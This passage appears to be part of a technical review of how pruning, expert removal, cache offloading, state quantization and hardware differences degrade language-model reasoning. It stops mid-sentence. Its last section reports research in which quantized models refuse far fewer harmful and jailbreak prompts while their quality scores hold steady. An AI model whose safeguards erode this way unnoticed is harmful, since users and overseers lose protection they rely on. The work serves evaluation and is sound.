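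In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much reasoning a pruned model can regain with modest resources. They removed about 25% of the layers from four models, then trained the pruned models on the original models' answers to tens of thousands of prompts. This worked better than training on the answers that came with the prompts.

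The table shows the share of each original score that the models kept after layers chosen by Block Influence were removed. The classification column averages seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and XSum tests writing short summaries of news articles.

| Model | Classification | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
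| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 26% | 39% | 30% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 40% | 51% | 72% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 86% |

Llama kept an average of 63.4% of its performance on the four generative tests, compared with 90% on the classification tests. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because guessing earns points only on the classification tests. Llama kept roughly 83% of its advantage over guessing on those tests, which isn't far above the 76% it kept on GSM8K. Its programming losses are more convincing evidence of a gap.

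The damage also extended beyond reasoning. Llama lost about as much in summarization as in mathematics, and Mistral lost almost all ability to summarize. Qwen's MMLU score fell from about 74% to 40%, while Llama's dropped only about one point, so testing on MMLU would have revealed the damage to Qwen but not to Llama.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried a setup that should have favored recovery on GSM8K. They had the original models write eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then trained all the pruned models' remaining weights on those solutions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

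These figures aren't upper limits, because both models did better with the general retraining that the specialized training was supposed to improve on. The pruned Llama had already scored 60.1% on GSM8K after the general retraining. Only 42.6% of the solutions in Mistral's specialized training data were correct, compared with 86% in Llama's. The experiment shows that training on the same kind of problem as the test isn't enough, but it can't show how much a better procedure would recover.

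Increasing the pruned Qwen's training data about tenfold, to a million answers from the original model, raised its GSM8K score from 29.4% to 47.9% but lowered its MBPP+ score from 31.5% to 20.6%. Its average generative retention barely changed, from 46.8% to 48.0%.

Milder pruning does less damage. Llama kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 73% of its MBPP+ score after two layers were removed and it was retrained. Shrestha and colleagues report that removing two layers increases speed by 10 to 15%.

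### Removing one layer at a time

The same study comes closest to testing whether reasoning can fail while the writing stays fluent. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral and ran the tests without retraining, restoring each layer before removing the next. They measured text quality by how often the model repeated four-token sequences and how similar its answers were to one another.

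Some layers were nearly redundant, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing certain other layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but barely changed the measures of text quality. The models also mostly retained their ability to summarize, except when removing a layer made their text degenerate in general.

Removing a layer could also make output more repetitive with little effect on reasoning. Without layer 24, Mistral became much more repetitive but solved about as many problems, because it gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. In other cases, such as Qwen without layer 2, output became more repetitive and reasoning also got worse.

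This supports the idea that reasoning can fail while the text stays fluent, although the measures are narrow. They detect repetition but not nonsense, and no people rated the answers. The summarization scores partly make up for this, because a model that wrote varied nonsense would have done badly on them.

In one published example, a pruned model is asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It sets up the problem correctly and explains each step, but it computes 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplies 364 by seven, gets that wrong too, and answers 2,448. The correct answer is 1,344.

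### Lost skills or a failure to write long answers

A pruned model might still be able to calculate but lose track during a long solution. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", each with a single-digit answer. They checked whether the correct digit was the model's most probable next token, so the model didn't have to write anything else.

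| Qwen2.5 7B | Next token correct | Correct in a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After retraining | 74% | 59% |

Pruning made the model much worse at arithmetic even when it didn't have to write an answer. Averaged over three model families, accuracy on the next-token test fell from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it to only 51.1%. Having to write an answer lowered accuracy by about 15 points in all three versions, so pruning didn't noticeably add to that difficulty.

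The pruned models showed a similar loss in programming, often failing to match brackets, as in `arr[n - 1 - i)`. On 200 artificial expressions that each lacked one closing bracket, pruning lowered Qwen's accuracy from 85% to 40%, and retraining raised it to 49.5%. Guessing among the three bracket types would score about 33%.

Shrestha and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the retrained pruned version. Faulty logic accounted for 67 of the original's errors and 66 of the pruned model's, while pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. They correctly conclude that calculation errors make up a larger share of the pruned model's failures, but the pruned model also fails much more often. On 1,000 problems, the original would make about 71 logic errors and 15 arithmetic errors, compared with about 466 and 162 for the pruned model.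 Most of the additional failures are therefore logic errors.

### Minitron and large-scale retraining

Nvidia retrained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, which has half the layers of its parent, on a much larger scale, using the parent's predictions on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues retrained it further and then measured 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+. Pruning had cut accuracy on the next-token arithmetic test from 58% to 13%, and they report that the later training didn't restore it.

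They call this case suggestive because Minitron differs from their own models in how many layers it lost, how the developers chose them and what data they used. The public version also lacks the final stages of training, which included mathematics, programming and instruction following. Minitron's developers reported stronger results after those stages.

It is also unclear which version of the parent model Minitron is being compared with. Shrestha and colleagues say that Minitron kept 49.2% of the original GSM8K score, which implies an original score of about 48.6%. That may be the parent's score before instruction training. Compared with the 79.3% they report for the instruction-trained Llama, Minitron would have kept only 30%. In either case, training on 94 billion tokens did not by itself restore the lost ability.

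### Removing individual weights

Wanda, a common method of weight pruning, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, and removes those with the lowest scores. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, much as GPTQ does after rounding. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that later parts of a model can partly compensate for missing ones, which helps explain why light pruning may do little harm.

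*Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a test of light pruning in which Wanda removed 20% of a model's weights. GPT-4o graded the model's chains of thought on competition problems, and the average grade rose slightly, from 2.50 before pruning to 2.63 after. There was no sign of serious harm, but the difference is too small to show that pruning improved the reasoning.

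At 50% pruning, the damage varies widely and often shows up in perplexity. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama-3 model had a perplexity of 55.6 after pruning with Wanda and 428.2 after pruning with the paper's own method. For Mistral, the same two methods gave 9.8 and 10.5.

Quantization usually does less harm than pruning for the same saving in memory. *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models* (Zhou, Kurz and Zhao, 2025) compared the two methods in six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion weights. It treated removing half the weights as equivalent to 8-bit storage, and removing three-quarters as equivalent to 4-bit storage.

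| Saving | Largest accuracy loss with quantization | Largest accuracy loss with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 points | 16.6 points |
| Three-quarters | 5.6 points | 48.1 points |

The comparison even favors pruning, because it ignores the space needed to record which weights remain. A simple map of their positions would add one bit for every original weight. But the seven tests cover short tasks such as HellaSwag and yes-or-no reading questions, so they don't measure long reasoning.

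Pruning did better in a few cases. On the yes-or-no questions, a distilled DeepSeek model scored 66.2% with half its weights removed and 50.1% with 8-bit AWQ. The 8-bit version was almost identical to the original internally, so the original probably scored about 50% as well. Pruning may have raised the score only by making the model give the more common answer more often.

The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two studies of longer reasoning in which quantization preserved most of the ability and pruning caused large losses. Removing layers also saves relatively little time and memory. Shrestha and colleagues report that removing a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B made it 1.3 times as fast and cut memory use by 22%. In llama.cpp's documentation, 4-bit quantization of the same model improved speed and memory use much more, though on a different setup.

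### Removing experts

Someone who removes experts from a mixture-of-experts model has to decide which ones to remove and what the model should do when its router, which picks experts for each token, picks a missing one. The choice of which experts to remove usually depends on sample text, and the type of text can determine which abilities the model keeps.

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed 25% of the experts from three models and replaced each with a constant, its average output. When they used general web text to choose the experts, the models kept 92 to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 0 to 17% of their programming scores. Their GSM8K scores depended heavily on the sample text:

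| Model | Original | Chosen with general text | Chosen with GSM8K training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 45.5% | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 37.5% | 24.6% | 37.8% |
| Moonlight | 73.8% | 32.6% | 73.8% |

The likely reason is that mathematics problems rely on a limited set of experts. The selection method takes into account how often the router uses each expert, so experts that matter for mathematics can look expendable when their use is measured on general text.

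Multiple-choice tests are not always the last to show damage from pruning. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B, using text from the same field as each generative test to choose which experts to remove. Scores fell from 72.1% to 50.3% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on programming and from 88.7% to 85.7% on mathematics. When the researchers used general web text instead, programming scores collapsed, and some models stopped producing coherent text.

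Good results on one kind of generative task don't guarantee good results on others either. With half its experts removed, Kimi K2 scored 62.4% on ordinary programming tests, against 63.1% before, and improved slightly at fixing bugs in real software projects. But its score on conversations that required several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. A company that tested only the model's programming could deploy it as an assistant without noticing this drop.

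Testing a pruned model on the same type of problem used to choose its experts is especially misleading. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a model pruned to preserve its performance on GSM8K. It still solved 87.3% of those problems, down from 96.7%, but its score on the harder MATH set fell from 97.4% to 33.0%. Its score also fell from 96.3% to 15.2% on a programming test and from above 93% to zero on two recent mathematics competitions.

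Pruning can still be useful for a narrow purpose. In one test by Ali and colleagues, a DeepSeek-V2-Lite model with 25% fewer experts and 4-bit weights scored 4.25 points higher on GSM8K than a version that saved the same memory through quantization alone. On general tasks, quantizing all the experts to 3 bits worked better.

### When the failure is visible

Many pruned models fail in ways that users would notice. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and caused repetitive output, while removing three others raised perplexity only to 8.71. In two of the models that Ali and colleagues pruned, 39 to 100% of the programs they classified weren't valid Python, which anyone who tried to run them would have noticed.

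Long reasoning often ends in loops when layers are removed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from two reasoning models. With one layer missing, s1.1-7B repeated "Therefore, 17 divides 83521-17" many times in one solution. In another, it reached the right answer but kept generating doubts about it, much like the overthinking that Lotfi and colleagues saw in quantized models. The other model, Qwen3-8B, still mostly worked with one layer removed but broke down with two or three removed. Further training on up to 10,000 reasoning examples didn't restore either model.

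Visible failures can occur alongside silent ones. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned some of the weights from a distilled DeepSeek model and retested it on problems it had solved before.

| Test | Weights removed | Still right | Never finished reasoning | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 10% | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Harder MATH-500 problems | 10% | 89% | 3% | 8% |
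| Harder MATH-500 problems | 50% | 68% | 19% | 13% |

Chance flips may explain many of the wrong answers at 10%. Between 10% and 50%, the largest increase was in answers that never finished, which are easy to detect. *OBC-Prune* (2026), for example, counts outputs that reach at least 98% of the longest observed length. Discarding unfinished answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the share of finished LiveCodeBench answers that were correct also fell, from 84% to 62%.

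## Experiments on offloading, cache compression and different hardware

Exact offloading leaves a model's answers essentially unchanged, but it can be very slow. In *KVSwap*, Zhang, Xia and Wang (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on a small Nvidia board for embedded devices, with a 32,000-token text and the key-value (KV) cache on a fast solid-state disk. FlexGen, a system that fetches the whole cache for every new token, produced 0.4 tokens per second, compared with 6.9 for their own system, KVSwap, which fetches only a selected part of the cache.

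### How approximate offloading chooses what to fetch

Most earlier keys match the current token's query poorly and barely affect the result, so software could skip them if it could identify the few good matches. Finding those matches exactly would require reading every key, which offloading is supposed to avoid. Approximate systems therefore keep a smaller stand-in for the keys in fast memory and use it to estimate which ones match well.

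Bocharnikov and colleagues give the details for ShadowKV. Besides the group averages described earlier, it keeps a compressed copy of the keys on the chip (for Llama-3.1-8B, 160 numbers per token in each layer instead of 1,024). It moves the values to main memory once the model has read the prompt. A prompt of 20,000 tokens has 2,500 groups of eight. With the default settings, each layer then goes through these steps for every new token:

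1. The model computes a query from the current token.
2. The software multiplies the query by each of the 2,500 averages, which gives every group a score.
3. It picks the 39 groups with the highest scores. They contain 312 tokens, or 1.56% of the prompt.
4. It fetches the values of those tokens from main memory and rebuilds their keys from the compressed copy.
5. The model applies attention to these tokens, the 32 most recent ones and 384 "outliers" that fit their groups badly, which stay on the chip.

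The averages are a weak point, because a query's score against an average key is just the average of its scores against the eight keys:

$$q \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} k_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} q \cdot k_i.$$

Suppose one group has one key that scores 8 and seven that score 0, while another has eight keys that each score 1.5. The averages are 1 and 1.5, so the software ranks the second group higher. But attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so the key that scores 8 would have had a weight of $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, against $8e^{1.5} \approx 36$ for the whole second group. The outlier store is meant to retain such keys, but it has limited room.

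The usual checks barely test the selection step in these systems. The model reads the prompt with its full cache, and selection starts only when it begins to write. A perplexity run normally processes the whole test text as if it were a prompt, and so does a multiple-choice test that scores the options without generating text. Both could match the original model's scores almost exactly even if the selection were terrible.

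### Finding every record in a long text

Developers had mostly tested approximate offloading on tasks that need only one or two facts, so Bocharnikov and colleagues built the Text2JSON test, which needs many more. Each of its 500 items mixes ordinary web passages with made-up records of doctors, films, organizations or products, and the model must list every record of one type with its details. The texts are 10,000 to 63,500 tokens long, and the correct lists have 3 to 20 entries.

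The score falls when a model omits items or invents them. If a text describes ten doctors and the model correctly lists eight but adds one who doesn't exist, it scores 8/(8 + 1 + 2), or 73%.

The test needs little reasoning, so a lower score mostly reflects trouble finding the information. The table also includes two older tests. One has 11 facts hidden in 128,000 tokens, and the other requires the model to turn a web page's code into a table. LRQK is a competing system that scores keys one by one, and YAKV is the researchers' replacement for ShadowKV.

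| Model and test | Original | ShadowKV | LRQK | YAKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Text2JSON | 91.3 | 69.4 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 11 hidden facts | 98.9 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, web page to table | 50.5 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, Text2JSON | 97.9 | 80.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, web page to table | 59.7 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Text2JSON | 46.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 30.6 |

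With the official ShadowKV code, Llama-3.1-8B scored nearly as well as the original on RULER, a popular benchmark that mostly asks for one or a few facts hidden in a long text. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain why the same code did much worse on Loong, a set of questions that draw on many documents. In a preliminary run, the share of perfect answers to Loong's "chain of reasoning" questions fell from 18% to 6%. The size of the loss on Loong is uncertain. Every category lost at least 9.9 points in that run, but the overall loss in the main results is only 6.0, so the two runs must have differed in some way.

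The number of facts can't fully explain the losses, because Qwen3-4B lost only 6 points when it had to find 11 facts in 128,000 tokens. This may be partly because a percentage budget allows more tokens on longer texts. ShadowKV's 1.56% amounts to 2,000 tokens in a 128,000-token text, but only about 310 in a typical Text2JSON item.

### Where the loss comes from

Bocharnikov and colleagues examined ShadowKV's components and found that key compression was one cause of the performance loss. With the default compression, the models still fell short of the original even when the software loaded ten times the default number of tokens. Without it, they came close once the software loaded 5 to 10% of the tokens, which is still several times the default budget.

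Either the models needed that many tokens or the software was picking the wrong ones. An experiment tested this with an ideal selector, which computes every true score and always takes the best matches. It's useless in practice because it reads all the keys, but it shows what a perfect choice could achieve. It matched the original with far fewer tokens than ShadowKV's averages required. Smaller groups and twice as much room for outliers didn't close the gap.

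YAKV replaces the averages with a rough 2-bit copy of every key, kept on the chip. This takes no more memory, since one 16-bit average for eight keys also works out to 2 bits per key. YAKV then fetches 4-bit versions of the chosen keys and values, which are small enough that it can load 3.1% of the tokens while moving the same amount of data.

On Text2JSON, this removed almost all of the loss in both Qwen models, so the loss there came from how ShadowKV compressed and selected keys, not from offloading itself. On the web-page test, both models lost about a third of their score with YAKV, so the researchers' description of its Qwen results as "near-lossless" is too generous there. The ideal selector wasn't part of that test, so it's unclear whether a better choice of tokens would fix the problem.

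YAKV generates more tokens per second in total than the full cache, but each user waits longer for each token. On one Nvidia chip, Qwen3-30B with the full cache had room for only one request, at 26 tokens per second. With YAKV, the chip served 32 requests at a combined 76 tokens per second, and each user's wait per token rose from 38 to 420 milliseconds.

Whether these failures would be silent depends on the model. Llama often got stuck or produced invalid structures, which any program reading the output would reject. Bocharnikov and colleagues don't say what Qwen's wrong answers looked like. ShadowKV's 69% could come from broken output in about a quarter of cases, or from valid lists that are each missing a few records. Only the missing records would be a silent failure, and they would be hard to catch, because a reader who sees a valid list of eight doctors can't tell from the list that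 there should be ten.

### RULER under a tighter memory budget

Zhang and colleagues did find large losses on RULER when they tested ShadowKV. They set a memory budget of about 310 MiB for 32,000 tokens of text in Llama-3.1-8B, or 1/13 of the full cache. The original model averaged 91.6%. ShadowKV lost 52.3 points, and an improved version of another system, InfiniGen, lost 78.7. Zhang and colleagues label these as relative losses, but they are percentage points, since a task with an original score of 98.8 shows a maximum loss of 98.8 rather than 100. KVSwap lost 2.6 points on the faster of two disks.

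This is consistent with the near-perfect RULER scores that Bocharnikov and colleagues got from ShadowKV, because they used its default settings. Zhang and colleagues found that those settings take about 340 MiB for a text half as long. To fit ShadowKV into the smaller budget, they had to compress its keys further and change its groups and outlier store. RULER can therefore expose very poor selection, but moderately poor selection can pass because a model can find one or two facts despite many selection errors.

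Within RULER, the squeezed ShadowKV lost nothing on the easiest single-fact task but 86 points on a slightly harder one. It lost only 5.0 points on average on LongBench, a collection of more natural long-text tasks, so a deployer who tested only on LongBench would have missed the large loss on RULER. The loss also depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B and the same fraction of the cache, ShadowKV lost 9.6 points on RULER instead of 52.3.

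KVSwap avoids some of ShadowKV's weaknesses. It uses compressed keys only to choose which groups of tokens to load, then computes with the original keys. It also scores each group by its best member instead of its average, so one excellent match is enough to select the group. Small implementation choices can still greatly reduce its accuracy. KVSwap normally holds the newest tokens in memory until they form a complete group. When Zhang and colleagues turned this off, accuracy on three tasks fell from 86.9% to 57.9% with groups of two, and from 84.4% to 30.6% with groups of twelve.

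Their results also let us compare short answers with written reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered multi-document questions once in the ordinary LongBench tests and once in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes a chain of thought first. Both averages appear to cover the same three tasks. The table gives the loss in points.

| System and cache budget | Ordinary answers (original 44.6) | With a chain of thought (original 62.5) |
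|---|---|---|
| KVSwap, 1/13 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| ShadowKV, 1/13 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| KVSwap, 1/34 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| ShadowKV, 1/34 | 15.3 | 47.5 |

The losses were larger in thinking mode, even relative to the original's higher score there. At the smaller budget, ShadowKV lost 34% of the original's score on ordinary answers and 76% with a chain of thought. This is likely because the software makes a new selection for every token, so a longer answer gives it more chances to miss something. The two runs may also have differed in other settings, and these questions test combining facts from documents, which isn't the same as solving a hard mathematics problem.

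### Skipping or replacing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may pick an expert that isn't in fast memory. The software can wait for it to load, skip it or use another expert that is already loaded. *MoE-CORE* (2026) describes an optional form of substitution in which the software always waits for experts with high router scores. If a low-scoring expert is missing, the software looks for a loaded one whose score was just too low to be selected, runs that instead, and gives its output the weight intended for the missing expert. If no loaded expert scores close enough, it loads the missing one. *SMoE* (2025) uses a similar rule and describes the loss of accuracy as negligible.

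Carefully choosing which experts to drop or replace seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on short mathematics problems. *Beyond Uniform Experts* (2026) tests a method that drops or reroutes experts of low importance. At the paper's preferred setting, the method cut the time per token by 14 to 17%, while scores fell by 0.66% on GSM8K and 0.86% on MMLU. Choosing the replacement expert deliberately also gave better GSM8K scores than choosing one at random.

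*MoBiLE* (2025) reports that simply halving the number of active experts reduced GSM8K accuracy by 8.5% in a Qwen model and 14.4% in OLMoE. The order reversed in programming, where the Qwen model lost 11.6% and OLMoE lost 1.8%. MoBiLE's own method recovered much of the loss by running fewer experts by default and the full number for some tokens.

Skipping experts can also raise perplexity more than it harms reasoning. In one comparison in *ACE* (2026), the DiEP method raised perplexity from 7.01 to 12.09, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 84.6% to 79.8%. A gentler method, NAEE, raised perplexity to 7.80 and left the average score on seven tests almost unchanged, though the score on one of them, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell by 4.5 points. Judging these versions by perplexity alone would overstate DiEP's loss in mathematics and might miss NAEE's loss in programming.

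The GSM8K results for offloaded experts are weak evidence about long reasoning, because a typical solution takes only a few hundred tokens. A chain of thought can be fifty times longer, and an expert may be substituted at every layer for every token.

### Compressed recurrent memory

Quantizing the recurrent state that some models use in place of most of the KV cache is riskier than quantizing the cache itself. Software rounds each cache entry once, but it rounds a recurrent state again after every update, and part of each error survives into the next. In a simplified version of the formula in *STEPQuant*, the accumulated error is

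$$E_t = r E_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the new rounding error and $r$ is the share of the old state that the model retains. If the rounding errors are independent and of similar size, the accumulated error settles at about $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a single one. That is 2.3 times for $r = 0.9$ and 22 times for $r = 0.999$. The parts of the state with the longest memory therefore suffer most, and the measurements in *STEPQuant* agree (rank correlation 0.80 between memory length and accumulated error).

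The table shows how plain rounding of the state affected Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights stayed in 16 bits. HMMT and AIME are mathematics competitions, and the model answered each of their problems 64 times.

| | 32-bit state | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 87.7% | 78.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| HMMT 2026 | 74.2% | 58.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.0% | 87.4% | 34.0% |
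| MMLU | 82.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Average tokens per AIME answer | 9,730 | 15,440 | 25,620 | 53,280 |

At 4 bits, the model solved no competition problems but still scored 78.8% on MMLU, which required only short answers. The collapse would be obvious to anyone who used the model for long tasks. Its AIME answers averaged 53,280 tokens against a limit of 65,536, and those of a Kimi model averaged 63,400. The collapse also showed in other short tests. Kimi scored 17% on a test with two options per question, well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because it often failed to answer in the required form.

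The 8-bit version comes much closer to silent degradation. It lost 9 points on AIME and 16 on HMMT, while its MMLU and MATH-500 scores hardly changed. The main outward sign is that its answers are longer. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, fell from 77.1% to 5.4% on AIME with the same 8-bit rounding. The finding that 8-bit weights are nearly lossless doesn't carry over to 8-bit recurrent states.

As with *ReplaySSM*, the difficulty of the problems may explain part of these losses. A separate experiment in *STEPQuant* avoids this issue by feeding the model a fixed text one token at a time. With Qwen's state at 6 bits, perplexity was about 11% above the original model's over the first 256 tokens and about eight times the original's over the last 256 of 6,144. When the model read text in one pass, as in a normal perplexity test, the software rounded the state only once, at the end, and the predictions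 matched the original's, so the standard test would have missed the loss.

The damage can often be avoided. *STEPQuant* proposes giving more bits to the long-lived parts of the state and finer steps to the parts that most affect the output. With its state stored at about 6 bits, Qwen3.8 averaged 80.59% on seven long tests, compared with 80.60% with the original state. At about 4 bits, the method still worked well for Qwen3.8, but Qwen3.6-35B dropped to 33.3% on AIME.

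### The same model on different machines

A model's score can also change without compression. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four unmodified models on two types of chip, with two or four chips and three batch sizes (the number of requests a machine handles together). They set the models to always choose the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time.

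The answers differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. BF16, the 16-bit format that most models use, can't represent any number between 1 and 1.0078. One of the paper's examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. Chips split long sums into pieces and add up the partial results, and the split depends on the hardware and the batch size.

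Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers could differ from that token on. On MATH-500, the distilled Qwen 7B gave differing answers to more than 90% of the problems, and the first difference came after about 65 tokens on average.

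The largest effect on accuracy was for the same model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. The paper's headline figure of 9% is the standard deviation across the 12 setups, not the largest gap between two of them. In the six setups with one type of chip, accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 correct answers. The share of heads in 30 independent coin flips would also have a standard deviation of about 9 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation across setups was 1 point.

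This variation is random and largely disappears with repetition. When Yuan and colleagues let the model sample its tokens and averaged 64 answers per problem, the six setups scored between 54.2% and 55.2% in BF16. Their average was 54.9%, compared with 54.4% in 32-bit arithmetic, so the lower precision caused no measurable loss. The distilled Llama 8B scored about 1 point lower in BF16 on AIME and 1 point higher on MATH-500. The apparent 16-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B in BF16 is almost certainly a copying error in the tables, because the six scores are identical to another model's.

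With 32-bit arithmetic, the distilled Qwen scored 43.3% in all six setups when it always chose the most probable token. This precision makes results reproducible but takes about twice the memory and time. The score isn't necessarily representative, since it was 11 points below the same model's average with sampling.

Exact offloading can have the same effect if it moves part of the computation to another processor. Many individual answers may change without the model getting any worse. Someone who tests the original once on one machine and the compressed version once on another could therefore see a 10-point drop on a small test even if compression caused none of it. Repeated runs on the same hardware can separate random variation from a systematic loss, because averaging reduces only the random variation. Some differences between machines are also systematic, such as the compiler fault that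 degraded some of Anthropic's answers in 2025.

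## Safety tests on compressed models

A compressed model can keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge while refusing fewer harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether good quality scores can justify skipping a safety test. Kadadekar compared 51 combinations of model and format. The six models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and have at most about 7 billion weights each. The formats are GGUF, down to 2 bits, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

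Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference text by meaning, and ROUGE-L, which compares them by shared wording. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal) and questions about misconceptions and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a model version a "hidden danger" if its quality is at most 2 points below the baseline and its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. The baseline was the 16-bit version where available and otherwise the most precise version. Nine of the 45 non-baseline versions met both criteria, and another narrowly missed the quality cutoff.

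| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
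| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | 2-bit GGUF | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B also became less safe, but their quality collapsed too, so an ordinary check would have caught them. In GGUF versions with 5 or more bits, refusals changed by at most 2.7 points. The same was true of the common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, although Kadadekar rejected one of its six versions after the full set of checks.

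Those GGUF maximums are based on labels from a judge model, Gemma 3. Kadadekar also counted refusals by matching phrases, and the two counts can differ widely, for example by 65 points for Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M. By Gemma 3's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama in the table wouldn't meet the 10-point rule. No people checked the labels, but a second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched Gemma 3's on 90% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category.

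Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each of six models. All 36 pairs of measures had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This doesn't show that the relationship really reverses between models, because noise alone would usually give a pair mixed signs. If each sign were a coin flip, all six models would agree only 3% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^6$). Still, the result gives no support for using quality as a stand-in for safety.

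### Quantization or a change of software?

The largest losses may not come from quantization alone. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in llama.cpp, through a program called Ollama, and used separate software for AWQ and for GPTQ. Each model had only one baseline, so some of the changes in the table include any effect of switching programs.

Several results suggest a difference in how the software formatted prompts or limited answers. Such a difference could raise a model's BERTScore by 8 points, while there is no obvious reason why rounding to 4 bits would. Phi-2's refusal rate fell by 55 points, although Microsoft released the model without safety training, so its refusals probably depended on how the software presented the request. By the judge's count, refusal rates changed by as much as 57 points with AWQ, compared with 2.7 points with a GGUF format of about the same size.

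Testing the 16-bit originals in all three programs would separate the two causes. A deployer has reason to worry either way, because users get the model and the software together. But if the software is the cause, switching to a more precise format wouldn't help.

### Internal measurements and a screen based on wording

Kadadekar then examined the internals of the six original models and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions for signs that could identify the dangerous ones. One measurement used the refusal direction, which is roughly the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Quantization barely changed this direction, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 (1 means identical) in every quantized version, even where refusals fell sharply.

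Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in how well its confidence matched its accuracy didn't separate dangerous versions from the rest either. Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the safer versions. With only 11 quantized versions, these tests could have missed a moderate effect. The stable refusal direction also fits the software explanation, in which the weights would still support refusal.

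A screen based on the wording of refusals worked better. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) tracks four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly refusals are spread across openings, and their average length. The score is

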